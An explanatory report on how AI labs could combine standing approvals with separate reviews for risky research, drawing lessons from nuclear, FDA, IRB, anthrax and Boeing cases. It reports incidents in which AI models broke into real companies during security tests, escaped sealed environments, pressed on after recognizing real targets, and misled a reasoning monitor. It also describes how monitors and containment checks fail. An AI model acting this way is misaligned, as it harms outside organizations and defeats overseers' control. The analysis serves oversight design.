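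Comments on the NRC's proposed reactor licensing revamp were due August 31 (Nuclear News, *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*, 2026). The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when the NRC finalized a separate rule on the use of test data. gHale (2026), in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, called that rule the first major change to reactor regulations under the same executive order.

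AI developers would struggle to copy the numerical test. Nuclear engineers have decades of operating experience with the current reactors, and their risk models estimate the chance of particular accidents. Nobody has a comparable model for an AI agent. A score on a hacking test measures an agent's skill, but the chance of an accident also depends on which systems the agent can access and how it tends to behave.

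### Changes that FDA approves in advance

Manufacturers of medical devices often want to retrain their AI software on new data. A predetermined change control plan lets them agree on such changes with the FDA when they first apply to sell the device. The plan can cover significant changes that would otherwise need separate authorization, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains.

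FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their impact. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer then doesn't need a new submission for each change in the plan.

For example, a company might make software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals, provided each new version found at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans and gave no more false alarms than the old one. Under the plan, the company couldn't release a version that found only 93%. If the plan covered only adults, the company also couldn't use it to extend the software to children.

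Under such a plan, the size of a change matters less because FDA has already accepted the change, even if it is significant, on condition that the new version passes the agreed tests. The manufacturer runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed. FDA can inspect the manufacturer's records afterward but doesn't approve each result.

The device maker's plan lists changes that may go ahead, whereas Stanford's list names changes that must go back for review. A change that nobody foresaw may therefore proceed at Stanford, but a device maker has to follow the ordinary rules, which may require a new submission. This makes a list of permitted changes safer for dangerous work, though it will send some harmless changes to the reviewer.

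Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) suggests that these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. To use one, the developer must know what it will change and how to test the result. An AI lab could do this for routine updates. For example, the reviewer could agree in advance that new checkpoints may enter the flaw-finding program if they score below a certain level and the sealed environment passes inspection. Exploratory research is much harder to plan this way because the team may not know what it wants to try next month.

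### Triggers for machine learning

Some ethics boards already require review when a study changes its use of AI, though their concern is the people taking part in the study. The University of Michigan's *AI Use in Human Research Studies* requires IRB approval before any such change. Read literally, this rule could cover rewording a single prompt.

*IRB Review of AI in Medical Research* (Huang, 2026) separates the use of a fixed model from changes to its prompts or tools, updates to its weights, and learning that continues during the study. Huang is a radiology professor who reviews AI studies at Emory University, but the slides aren't official university policy. Continued learning is a problem for any rule that requires a new review only when somebody proposes a change, because the model can change without anyone deciding to change it. In one of Huang's examples, the researchers avoid this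 by locking the model version, weights and prompt before they begin the analysis.

A lab worried about dangerous capabilities would need a different list. Six candidates are:

| Trigger | Kind | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Named change | The team doesn't know that a connection exists |
| New tools | Named change | The agent uses an approved tool to build or install another |
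| Removal of safeguards | Named change | The team weakens a safeguard without removing it |
| Hazardous data | Risk test | Nobody recognizes the dangerous part of a huge data set |
| A stronger base model | Risk test or measured limit | The new model is stronger only at a skill the lab didn't compare |
| An evaluation result above a set level | Measured limit | The dangerous skill isn't in the evaluation |

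The lab could check for some of the named changes automatically. The software that launches runs could compare each run's settings with the approved ones and block the run if the team had added a tool. This would take almost no effort per run, and it wouldn't depend on the team remembering the list.

Hazardous data requires more judgment. A collection of public code will contain some working attacks, so a rule against any such material would send almost every coding project to the reviewer. The lab could limit the amount, or ask whether the team chose the data because it contained attacks. The second option is better because a small set of well-chosen examples might teach a model more than a large amount of scattered code.

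The triggers also differ in timing. A team knows before a run that it will add a tool, but it gets an evaluation result only after training the model. An approval should therefore specify what stops when a result crosses the limit. If the approval only requires the team to submit a form, training might continue for weeks while the reviewer reads it.

### Why computing power is a weak trigger

If the amount of computation in a run determines when a new review is needed, the lab can review safe changes unnecessarily and miss dangerous ones. The advantage of this trigger is that the lab can measure it automatically, without anyone having to judge what is dangerous.

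A common estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

6 × number of weights × number of tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would take about 9 × 10^24 operations. Suppose the lab's approval requires a new review for any run above 10^24.

The team now fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens of working computer attacks. By the same estimate, this takes about 3 × 10^19 operations, or 1/300,000 of the original training. The run is far below the limit even though it may teach the model a dangerous skill. Repeating the original training with a different random starting point would take nine times the limit but would probably produce a very similar model.

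Some changes use no training computation, such as connecting an agent to the internet or deleting the instruction that tells it to stop and ask a person. The team might also get much better results from an unchanged model by letting it make a hundred attempts at each task instead of one.

Lowering the limit to 10^19 would require a new review for the fine-tuning run, but also for many harmless ones. A compute limit is more useful as a backstop for large new training runs, whose results are hard to predict. The lab should still add up the compute used in related runs, because otherwise a team could stay under the limit by training the same model in ten stages.

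### Ten small changes

A team can also follow its triggers exactly and still end up far from what the reviewer approved. Suppose an animal committee's policy lets researchers add 10% more animals without consulting anyone, but doesn't specify 10% of what. If each increase were calculated from the latest total, ten increases would turn 100 animals into about 259.

Suppose a lab gets approval to train an agent that fixes software bugs. The agent works in a sealed environment, and staff read a record of every session. As a precaution, the lab also measures what share of 200 practice machines the agent can break into. The team must return for review if it connects the agent to the internet, removes a safeguard, or raises that share by more than five percentage points over the previous version.

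The first version breaks into 5% of the machines. The team then makes one change a month:

| Month | Change | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More bug-fixing tasks of the same kind | 7% |
| 2 | Some tasks involve security bugs | 11% |
| 3 | Sessions last two hours instead of 30 minutes | 14% |
| 4 | A newer base model of the same size | 19% |
| 5 | A reward for writing an input that proves a bug is real | 24% |
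| 6 | The agent keeps notes from one session to the next | 28% |
| 7 | Staff read one session in 20 | 28% |
| 8 | Sessions last ten hours | 32% |
| 9 | The agent can start copies of itself to share the work | 37% |
| 10 | The practice machines share a network | 41% |

None of these changes breaks the rule. The score never rises by more than five points in a month, and reading fewer sessions weakens a safeguard without removing it. Each change could also have a sensible purpose. For instance, longer sessions help with difficult bugs, and an input that triggers a bug shows the programmer where to look.

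By the tenth month, though, the approval for a bug-fixing assistant covers a group of agents that write attacks and can move between machines overnight, while staff read 5% of the records. A reviewer who received this as a new application would surely have refused it, or at least demanded much stronger precautions. The changes also affect how risky the others are. Letting the agent copy itself would have been less worrying in month one, when sessions lasted half an hour and somebody read them all.

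The nuclear rule is open to a similar problem. When an operator assesses a change, it treats earlier changes made under the rule as already part of the safety report, so several minimal increases could add up. Counting the earlier changes makes sense because a new pump has to work with the pipes the plant has now. The rule's fixed limits provide some protection, since an operator can't exceed a design limit for a radiation barrier without the NRC's approval, no matter how many small changes it makes.

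Dapas and colleagues found a related mistake in industry guidance that the NRC had endorsed. One sentence could lead an operator to compare a revised calculation method with its previous revision instead of the version in the safety report, as the rule requires. They didn't think the sentence had caused the problems at San Onofre. But an AI lab could easily make the same wrong comparison, because developers naturally compare each new model with the last one.

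### Comparing with the original, expiry dates and capability checks

The most direct remedy is to compare each version with the one the reviewer last approved. Suppose the total rise since then can't exceed 15 points. In the example, the agent would pass 20% in month five, and the team would have to stop and apply for a new review. If the reviewer let the work continue, 24% would become the new baseline, and the next review would come in month ten. The team would face two reviews instead of none, but far fewer than one for every change.

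For this to work, the lab has to keep the approved agent, its software and the original test. If the lab later makes the test harder, it must run the old agent on the harder version to get a fair comparison. It should also list every change since the last approval. The list takes very little work, and from it the reviewer in month ten could see that staff had stopped reading most of the sessions, which the score would not show.

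If the approval instead expired after six months, the reviewer would see the whole program after the sixth change, when the score had reached 28%. A one-year limit would come too late to catch any of the ten changes. For the hypothetical lab with 40 programs, reviewing each program twice a year instead of once would double the time spent on program reviews. Much of the extra time would go to programs that had hardly changed, and reviewers who keep seeing nearly identical files may start to skim them.

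A capability check triggers a new review when the agent's score passes a set ceiling. If the ceiling were 25%, the program would go back to the reviewer in month six. Regular checks could catch a rise even if nobody deliberately changed the training, for example when somebody finds better instructions for the same agent. But they would miss the cut in human oversight, and the score may be too low if the agent recognizes the test and behaves differently.

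Each check also needs enough attempts to be reliable. With one attempt at each of the 200 machines, an agent whose true success rate was 25% could score from about 19% to 31% by chance. A five-point trigger would sometimes stop a harmless change or let a large one through. Five attempts at each machine would narrow the range to roughly 22% to 28%. If an attempt cost $5 in computing, each check would cost $5,000 instead of $1,000, not counting the cost of staff to maintain the machines and replace them when the agent has learned to beat them.

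## How one faulty approval spreads

The main objection to standing approval is that it repeats a reviewer's mistake in every experiment it covers. A lab with approval for a leaky test environment can run every later experiment exactly as agreed, and every one of them may leak. Expiry dates and change triggers help when work moves away from what the reviewer approved, but much less if the reviewer was wrong at the start.

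### Two hundred decisions or one

Suppose a lab plans 200 experiments, and any approval has a 1% chance of letting through a dangerous flaw. If a reviewer decides on each experiment separately and the errors are independent, the lab should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 faulty experiments. The chance that all 200 decisions are sound is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one fault is about 87%.

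If one decision covers all 200, there is a 99% chance that none is faulty and a 1% chance that all are, so the average is again two.

| | 200 separate, independent decisions | One shared decision |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of faulty experiments | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one | 87% | 1% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 200 are faulty | Practically zero | 1 in 100 |

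Whether one shared decision is worse than separate decisions depends on how the harm adds up. A security team might clean up after two break-ins but be overwhelmed by 200, and in that case the lab should prefer separate decisions. But if the danger is theft of a model's weights, the first theft does nearly all the damage, so the lab should care mostly about the chance of any fault at all, which is far lower with one shared decision.

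The calculation also assumes that both kinds of decision are equally reliable. A reviewer with one decision to make can spend much longer on it than a reviewer with 200 can spend on each. If the extra care cut the chance of error from 1% to 0.1%, the average would fall from two faulty experiments to 0.2. That possibility is a reason to spend the time, but nobody seems to have measured how much extra care reduces errors in practice, so the improvement can't be assumed.

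### Faults that show and faults that don't

The example so far assumes that nobody notices a fault until all 200 experiments are over. If a fault is obvious the first time it matters, a shared approval does much better, because the lab stops after one faulty experiment and corrects the procedure for the other 199. This happens only 1% of the time, so the average is 0.01 faulty experiments. With separate decisions, the average stays at two, because finding one mistake does not fix unrelated mistakes in other experiments.

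Most faults are somewhere between obvious and invisible. If each faulty experiment has a chance q of revealing the problem, and the lab runs the experiments one after another, a faulty shared approval will on average affect

(1 − (1 − q)^200) / q

experiments before the lab stops.

| Chance that a faulty experiment reveals the fault | Faulty experiments if the shared approval is wrong | Average, including the 99% of cases when it is right |
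|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5% | 20 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% | 181 | 1.8 |
| 0% | 200 | 2 |

Under these assumptions, the shared approval never has a worse average than separate decisions. When the fault is silent, the averages are equal, but the shared approval still carries a 1% chance of a very large failure. Running experiments in parallel also reduces the benefit. If all 200 start within the same hour, the first failure comes too late to stop the others.

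### One committee is not 200 reviewers

Separate reviews are rarely independent. The same few people usually make the decisions, often from the same form, and if none of them knows that a certain drug can damage the lungs, they will miss that risk every time. Johns Hopkins formally made separate decisions, but a single shortcut affected most of them.

Now suppose there is a 0.5% chance that the committee has a blind spot that makes all 200 decisions wrong. Otherwise, each decision independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The average is still about two faulty experiments, and the chance of at least one is still high, at 63%. But there is now also a 0.5% chance that all 200 are faulty. Under the single shared approval that chance was 1%, so the 200 separate reviews only halve the risk that was supposed to justify them.

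### Live anthrax from Dugway

For years, Dugway Proving Ground, a US Army site in Utah, sent out anthrax that was supposed to be dead. Hassell (2015), testifying to Congress for the Defense Department, said inactivated anthrax remained important for developing protection against biological threats. The laboratory grew the bacteria as spores, a dormant form that is hard to kill, exposed them to gamma radiation, and then tested the material for surviving spores.

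In May 2015, a commercial laboratory in Maryland found live anthrax spores in vials from Dugway. GAO counts 575 shipments of live anthrax to 194 laboratories and contractors from 2004 through 2015. The U.S. Army's investigation found recipients in all 50 states and nine foreign countries and traced the shipments to 17 production lots, an average of about 34 shipments per lot.

The fault went unnoticed partly because it hurt nobody. The Los Angeles Times' *Army says failures in leadership at biodefense lab led to mishandled anthrax* (2016) reports that no one fell ill, though 31 laboratory workers received antibiotics as a precaution. The fault was also common, with more than half of the batches in Dugway's inventory testing positive for live anthrax, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD's Live Anthrax Incident 'Will Never Happen Again'* (2015).

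A Defense Department review in July 2015 found no single root cause. Staff appeared to have followed their protocols correctly, but the protocols were deficient in three areas, which Inside Defense lists as the radiation dose, the test for surviving spores and the precautions against contamination. CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors* describes the failure to detect live spores after irradiation as the crucial misstep.

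Dugway tested its batches, which is a form of separate review, rather than relying on a single approval of its procedure. Bad batches passed because the test was weak. If a batch had ten surviving spores and the test used a tenth of the liquid, even a test that could detect every spore in its sample would miss all ten about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Repeating this test on every new batch would never reveal that it was too weak. The problem was discovered only when the Maryland laboratory found live spores.

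The finding that staff followed their protocols needs some qualification. *Army Blames 'Complacent' Leadership at Dugway for Anthrax Scandal* (2016) reports that Army investigators later found leaders had overlooked rigged data and careless laboratory work. But according to Federal News Network, the investigators did not conclusively link the management failures to the shipments. They also blamed wider failures across the department and a poor scientific understanding of how to kill anthrax spores reliably. Better managers might have caught the problem sooner, but honest and careful staff could still have shipped live anthrax under those protocols.

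### Boeing's delegated certification

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a case of faulty delegated judgment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, can let a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. This is delegated review, except that the delegates work for the applicant.

The MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. A false reading from a single sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, and 346 people died.

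A panel of American and foreign aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the MCAS software to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but not everyone at the FAA who needed to know about the change found out. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. In 2020, a House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

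Dugway's staff were repeating one procedure, so once investigators knew what was wrong with it, they could retest the stock and change the protocol for every later batch. Boeing's delegates made many decisions about different systems, most of which may have been right. No single correction would fix the wrong ones, so someone had to reopen the decisions, preferably starting with those that would have been most expensive for Boeing to get right.

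The remedies differ too. A faulty procedure needs a better test, ideally one designed by someone who didn't write the procedure. Faulty delegation may need delegates who don't depend on the applicant for their careers, and a rule about what they must tell the regulator. A better simulator test would not have helped if Boeing had not shared the result with the regulator.

The fault in the MAX was also repeated across the fleet, because one approval of the design covered every aircraft Boeing built to it. Airlines had nearly 400 of them by March 2019. The others kept flying after the first crash, even though a crash is about as visible as a fault can be. An FAA analysis after that crash estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing left the software as it was. The agency reminded pilots of the emergency procedure while Boeing worked on a fix,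 and the second crash came before the fix was ready. A shared approval has the advantage shown in the calculation only if somebody is willing to stop everything after the first failure.

### One testing company, four AI developers

Irregular, a company that tests models for several AI developers, built the environments for the security tests in which Claude models broke into real organizations. Other developers then found that the same unintended internet connection had affected their own tests. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that a model in one of Irregular's tests had broken into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Reuters reports in *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) that Meta had a similar case, which Irregular called the "exact same" issue. Sabin reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that Google's Gemini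 accessed the systems of three companies in May, also during tests by Irregular.

So one supplier's mistake reached at least four developers. A reviewer at any of them could have examined all of that developer's tests without knowing that its competitors used the same environments.

It is hard to say how many separate failures there were. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single test scenario and are "not materially separate incidents." Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one. His argument is stronger because, although the matching name explains several of the break-ins, Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios that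 had the open connection in common. Counting causes helps in deciding what to fix, but each organization the models broke into was a separate victim.

The fault was also hard to detect. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a program of 5,000 runs would have a 61% chance of finishing without an incident (0.9999^5,000). A clean record over thousands of runs was therefore weak evidence that the environment was sealed. The two victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything.

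The earliest known case dates from January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a set of records. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside security testing. An initial automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents again and no others of similar severity, according to Anthropic's September assessment. One wrong assumption about which records to include had affected the whole result of the first search, which is a weakness of any shared decision.

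### How far the models' judgment was at fault

An open connection is a procedural fault, but what followed also depended on how the models used it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September it had changed its view, and it now says that the models interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing and pursued the task recklessly.

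The details support the later view. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway, assuming the company was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed parts of that run with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 was more worrying because making the environment look more real did not meaningfully change its behavior until the evidence was unambiguous.

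Another Claude model, used only for internal research, did stop in the original run when it realized its target was real, but it continued the attack in most of the replays. A reviewer who had seen only the original run might have concluded that the model would reliably stop.

Google reached a milder conclusion about its own case. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that, according to Google, the model stopped once it determined the systems belonged to real companies, the incidents caused no damage, and they were not a case of misalignment. Google's and Anthropic's models may have behaved differently. But Anthropic's July account was also fairly mild, and the company revised it after running replays and examining the model's internal activity, so a first reading of the transcripts may not be enough to tell.

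A reviewer who relies on an agent's judgment delegates a decision to the agent in every run. An approval that depends on the agent noticing a mistake and stopping has the same weakness as the FAA's arrangement with Boeing, because the agent deciding whether to stop is also trying to finish the task.

### What each kind of check would have found

A reviewer approving the program could have found the open connection, but only by asking how anyone knew the environment was sealed. A person familiar with the matter told Sabin that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, which left room for different ideas about how the tests should run. Requiring both sides to sign the same description of the network might have exposed the disagreement before the first run.

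Reviewing each run's plan would have added almost nothing, because the plans wrongly described the environment as offline. Anthropic's seven bad runs differed from the others only in what the model did hours later. Reading the records afterward eventually revealed the problem, but by then the break-ins had happened.

An automatic check of the environment would have been the best of the three. Before each run, a program inside the environment tries to reach an outside address, and the run starts only if the attempt fails. The check takes seconds and doesn't depend on what anyone believes about the network. Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

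But the check has to try every route the model could use. If it tests the wrong machine or overlooks one kind of connection, it will pass every run and give false assurance, as Dugway's test for surviving spores did. Woodward makes a similar point to The Record about Irregular's plan to recheck its fictional company names before each run. Rechecking helps if a real company takes the name after the test was written, but not if the original search was too weak to find a company that already existed.

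Two other incidents from the same summer show where a connection check would fail altogether:

| | Irregular's open connection | UK government tests with internet access allowed | OpenAI's models escaping a sealed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program approval | Would help if the reviewer demanded proof of the seal | Could have set rules for using the internet | Unlikely to help |
| Review of each run's plan | Unlikely to help | Might have noticed the missing rules | Unlikely to help |
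| Automatic connection check | Would stop the run | No use, because the testers wanted a connection | Would pass, because the environment was sealed at the start |

The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately let agents download tools from the internet, but had not told them how they could and couldn't use the connection. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test, and OpenAI said two of them involved an OpenAI model. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. In the OpenAI case, models used a previously unknown flaw to get out of a sealed environment and then into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Only monitoring during the run has much chance of stopping an escape like that.

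Monitors can also make the same mistake as the model they watch. When Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the old incidents, those that block actions in real time reliably caught the behavior. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. A reviewer who relies on the applicant's account can be misled in the same way.

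### What the companies changed

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, the day it found signs of internet access. It admitted that it had largely been relying on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment. When the tests resumed, Anthropic required outside testers of its unreleased models to follow new practices if the models ran with reduced safeguards:

- They verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated, unless the test needs internet access and Anthropic has worked out with them how to halt a model that goes too far.
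- They have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without a connection, before the real runs begin.
- They confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for one somewhere it shouldn't.
- They tell the model which targets are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the connection turns out to be open, whereas "you do not have internet access" is then just false.
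- They monitor each run live and end it if the model goes outside the limits.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices. For its own tests, it also built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Its review of recent internal tests found other misconfigured environments that models had made use of. None of these led to a break-in outside, and the open connection at Irregular had the worst results of the faulty environments.

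People still have to act on the warnings. In a separate check of its training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings. It has also signed an agreement for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

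The other developers have published less. OpenAI said it would review how it identifies risky outside tests, agrees on their limits and decides when to allow internet access. Google said it had worked with its testing partner on changes to the partner's procedures, and Meta said in August that it was investigating.

Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded manual review of what models do, and set up an internal team to challenge the company's assumptions about containment. It also plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers, which addresses the misunderstanding. But Woodward told The Record that the company gave no dates, no names of people responsible, and no criteria outsiders could use to verify the improvements. Customers could ask for the results of the connection check before each run, which would be better evidence than another assurance that the environment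 is sealed.

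## Combining standing approval with separate review for high-risk AI work

After their models broke into other organizations' systems in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused a lot of research. They then let much of it resume under general rules but held the riskiest parts for individual review. In this mixed design, a standing approval covers ordinary work, while certain steps need a separate decision.

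### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back

OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. A workload is presumably a type of job, such as one evaluation, so a single decision might cover many runs.

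OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to anything involving computer attacks or Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, smaller-scale work continued under tighter controls while the company held back some larger training runs. The biggest of these restarted on August 28. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said that OpenAI's requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see," as quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

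Anthropic paused part of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. Each task comes in an environment that includes the tools and the scoring. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed human review.

An earlier freeze shows more clearly what a closer review can find. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it began a freeze of about a month on all changes to the environments in use, and it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and scoring that a model could cheat. It reinstated an environment only after someone had fixed it. Anthropic already had an automated review of every environment, so the second review found many problems that the automated one had missed or that staff hadn't dealt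 with.

The 10% figure doesn't show how many of the faults would have done harm. To find out what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It did this much less before the training, as did several public Claude models. All 80 environments were faulty, a much higher share than in a normal training run, but the result suggests that a scoring error can be a safety problem.

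### Gates before internal use

Employees often use a new model for weeks or months before the public can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that safety frameworks explicitly cover this period. Before anyone used a model internally, the developer would test whether it schemes (secretly pursues its own aims) and whether the company could control it if it did.

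Practice varied widely among the developers that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, surveyed for *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025). One company reported no formal risk requirements for broad internal use, while another said it made the same effort as for a public release. OpenAI said it would require extra safeguards during development for models that had reached, or that it expected to reach, its "Critical" level of capability, and that it had no such models. Less than a year later, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was such a model.

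OpenAI has since proposed a safety requirement that applies earlier. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's aspiration is for this documentation to be a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

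The people who decide mostly work for the developer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of shareholders, must approve a risk report if the company justifies going ahead partly by arguing that it adds little to existing risk. An outside party reviews the report if it concerns a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has redacted a lot of it. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an external review.

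A developer could instead set up something like an institutional biosafety committee, with delegated review for minor decisions. OpenAI's advisory group has some of the expertise this would need, but it only makes recommendations, whereas a biosafety committee can refuse to approve work. A company that wanted its committee to have that power would have to let it stop a profitable project. Preferably, the company would also publish the committee's minutes, as NIH's draft policy would require.

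### The three-stage framework for medical and educational AI

The most fully described mixed design comes from human-subjects research. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) divides a project into stages according to how close the AI is to affecting people. The project's researchers begin by stating what the system is for, who will use it, in what setting, and which decisions must not be based on it.

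Suppose a university wants software that predicts which students will struggle. In stage 1, the researchers train it on old records and nobody acts on its predictions. In stage 2, advisers might rate its predictions about past or invented students but may not use the predictions to help or discipline anyone. In stage 3, advisers act on the predictions for current students.

The IRB makes a new decision when a project moves from one stage to the next. A team can apparently train thousands of versions under a single stage 1 approval, since that stage consists of repeatedly building and testing algorithms on existing data. At the University of Washington, which uses a version of the framework, the first two stages usually qualify for expedited review, while stage 3 is more likely to go to the full board. The university generally consults AI experts on stages 2 and 3.

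Stage 3 also has its own conditions. People must be able to contest the AI's output without penalty, and participants should normally know that AI is involved. The researchers need a monitoring plan, with thresholds set in advance for changing or stopping the study, and a plan for switching the system off.

A lab worried about dangerous capabilities would have to change these stages. Training a model to attack computers might count as stage 1, the lightest, because nobody would be relying on its output. The lab could instead base the stages on access: a model with no tools, then an agent in a sealed environment, then an agent on a real network.

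Eto and colleagues report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted the framework, and *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls it an "emerging gold standard." Reviewers said it made them more confident, but there are no figures on whether they decided faster or protected participants better. Eto and colleagues criticize an earlier pilot in the Veterans Affairs health system for measuring reviewers' attitudes without showing that outcomes had changed, though their own evidence has the same gap.

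No published study seems to have compared any of these arrangements, at developers or universities, with reviewing everything separately or with using a standing approval alone. The case for combining the two approaches therefore rests mostly on reasoning about their burdens and risks.

### When a separate review is worth its cost

A separate review is worth its cost when

p × H × d > c.

Here p is the chance that a step causes serious harm under the standing approval, and H is the size of that harm. d is the further share of the harm that a separate review would prevent, and c is the burden of the review and the delay.

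Suppose a serious incident would cost $50 million, a separate review would prevent 30% of such incidents, and the review costs $200, or two hours at $100 an hour. If the chance of harm is 1 in 10,000, the review prevents an average of

0.0001 × $50,000,000 × 0.3 = $1,500

of harm, so the lab should do it. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the review prevents $1.50 of harm and wastes nearly all of the $200. The two sides are equal at a chance of about 1 in 75,000.

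A longer review has to prevent more to justify its cost. At a chance of 1 in 10,000, a twenty-hour review would cost $2,000 but save only $1,500. If the extra time raised the share prevented to 60%, the review would save $3,000 and be worthwhile.

Delay can cost much more than the reviewer's wages. If a cluster that costs $2,000 an hour sits idle for a day, c rises to about $48,000, and the review is worth its cost only if the chance of harm is above roughly 1 in 300. Labs can avoid much of this cost by running other work during the review. Reviewers can help by setting a deadline for their answer so the team can plan around it.

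### Nobody knows p

A lab can make reasonable guesses at the other three numbers. It knows what its reviewers are paid, and it can estimate H from past incidents or reduce it by limiting what a model can access. It could measure d by planting known faults in some applications and counting how many the reviewers find. The rule's central weakness is that the chance of serious harm is hard to estimate, because such harm is rare and the models keep changing.

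To be 95% sure that p is below the break-even point of 1 in 75,000, the lab would need about 225,000 runs (three times 75,000) with nothing going wrong. At 100,000 runs a year this would take more than two years, and by then the lab would have replaced its models several times. The clean record would also be weak evidence of how safe a run with new tools or a new kind of task would be.

Estimates of p can depend on the same mistaken belief that causes the harm. In Anthropic's first search, six of 141,006 security runs reached real organizations, or about 1 in 23,500. If each of those six could have done $50 million of damage, that rate is well above the break-even point. But anyone estimating it beforehand would have given a number close to zero, because they thought the tests were offline.

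Even at the true rate, reading every plan wouldn't have been worthwhile, because the plans contained the same error and d would have been close to zero. But an automatic connection check that costs one cent and prevents half of such incidents is worth running even when p is 1 in 10 million, because it prevents $2.50 of expected harm per run. The rule can therefore justify a cheap check on every run and expensive review for very few of them.

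Scrutinizing only the work that seems high-risk can leave a wrong risk estimate uncorrected. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The break-in came from an evaluation. OpenAI now also monitors evaluations with tools for all models above a certain capability.

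A lab could guard against this by separately reviewing some ordinary runs chosen at random. A hundred two-hour reviews a year would take 200 hours. The sampled runs would be very unlikely to include a disaster, but reviewing them might reveal open connections or missing monitors, which are much more common and often precede disasters. For irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, requiring a separate review every time would be safer than trusting anyone's estimate.

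### Forty programs and 100,000 runs

The hypothetical lab with 100,000 runs and 40 research programs could use three levels of approval. Each program gets a standing approval. For moderate changes, such as longer sessions in a sealed environment, the team notifies a reviewer and goes ahead unless the reviewer objects. For high-risk steps, such as connecting an agent to a real network or removing a safeguard, the team waits for consent.

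| Kind of decision | Number a year | Hours for each | Total hours | Total with ten times as many high-risk steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program approval | 40 | 30 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
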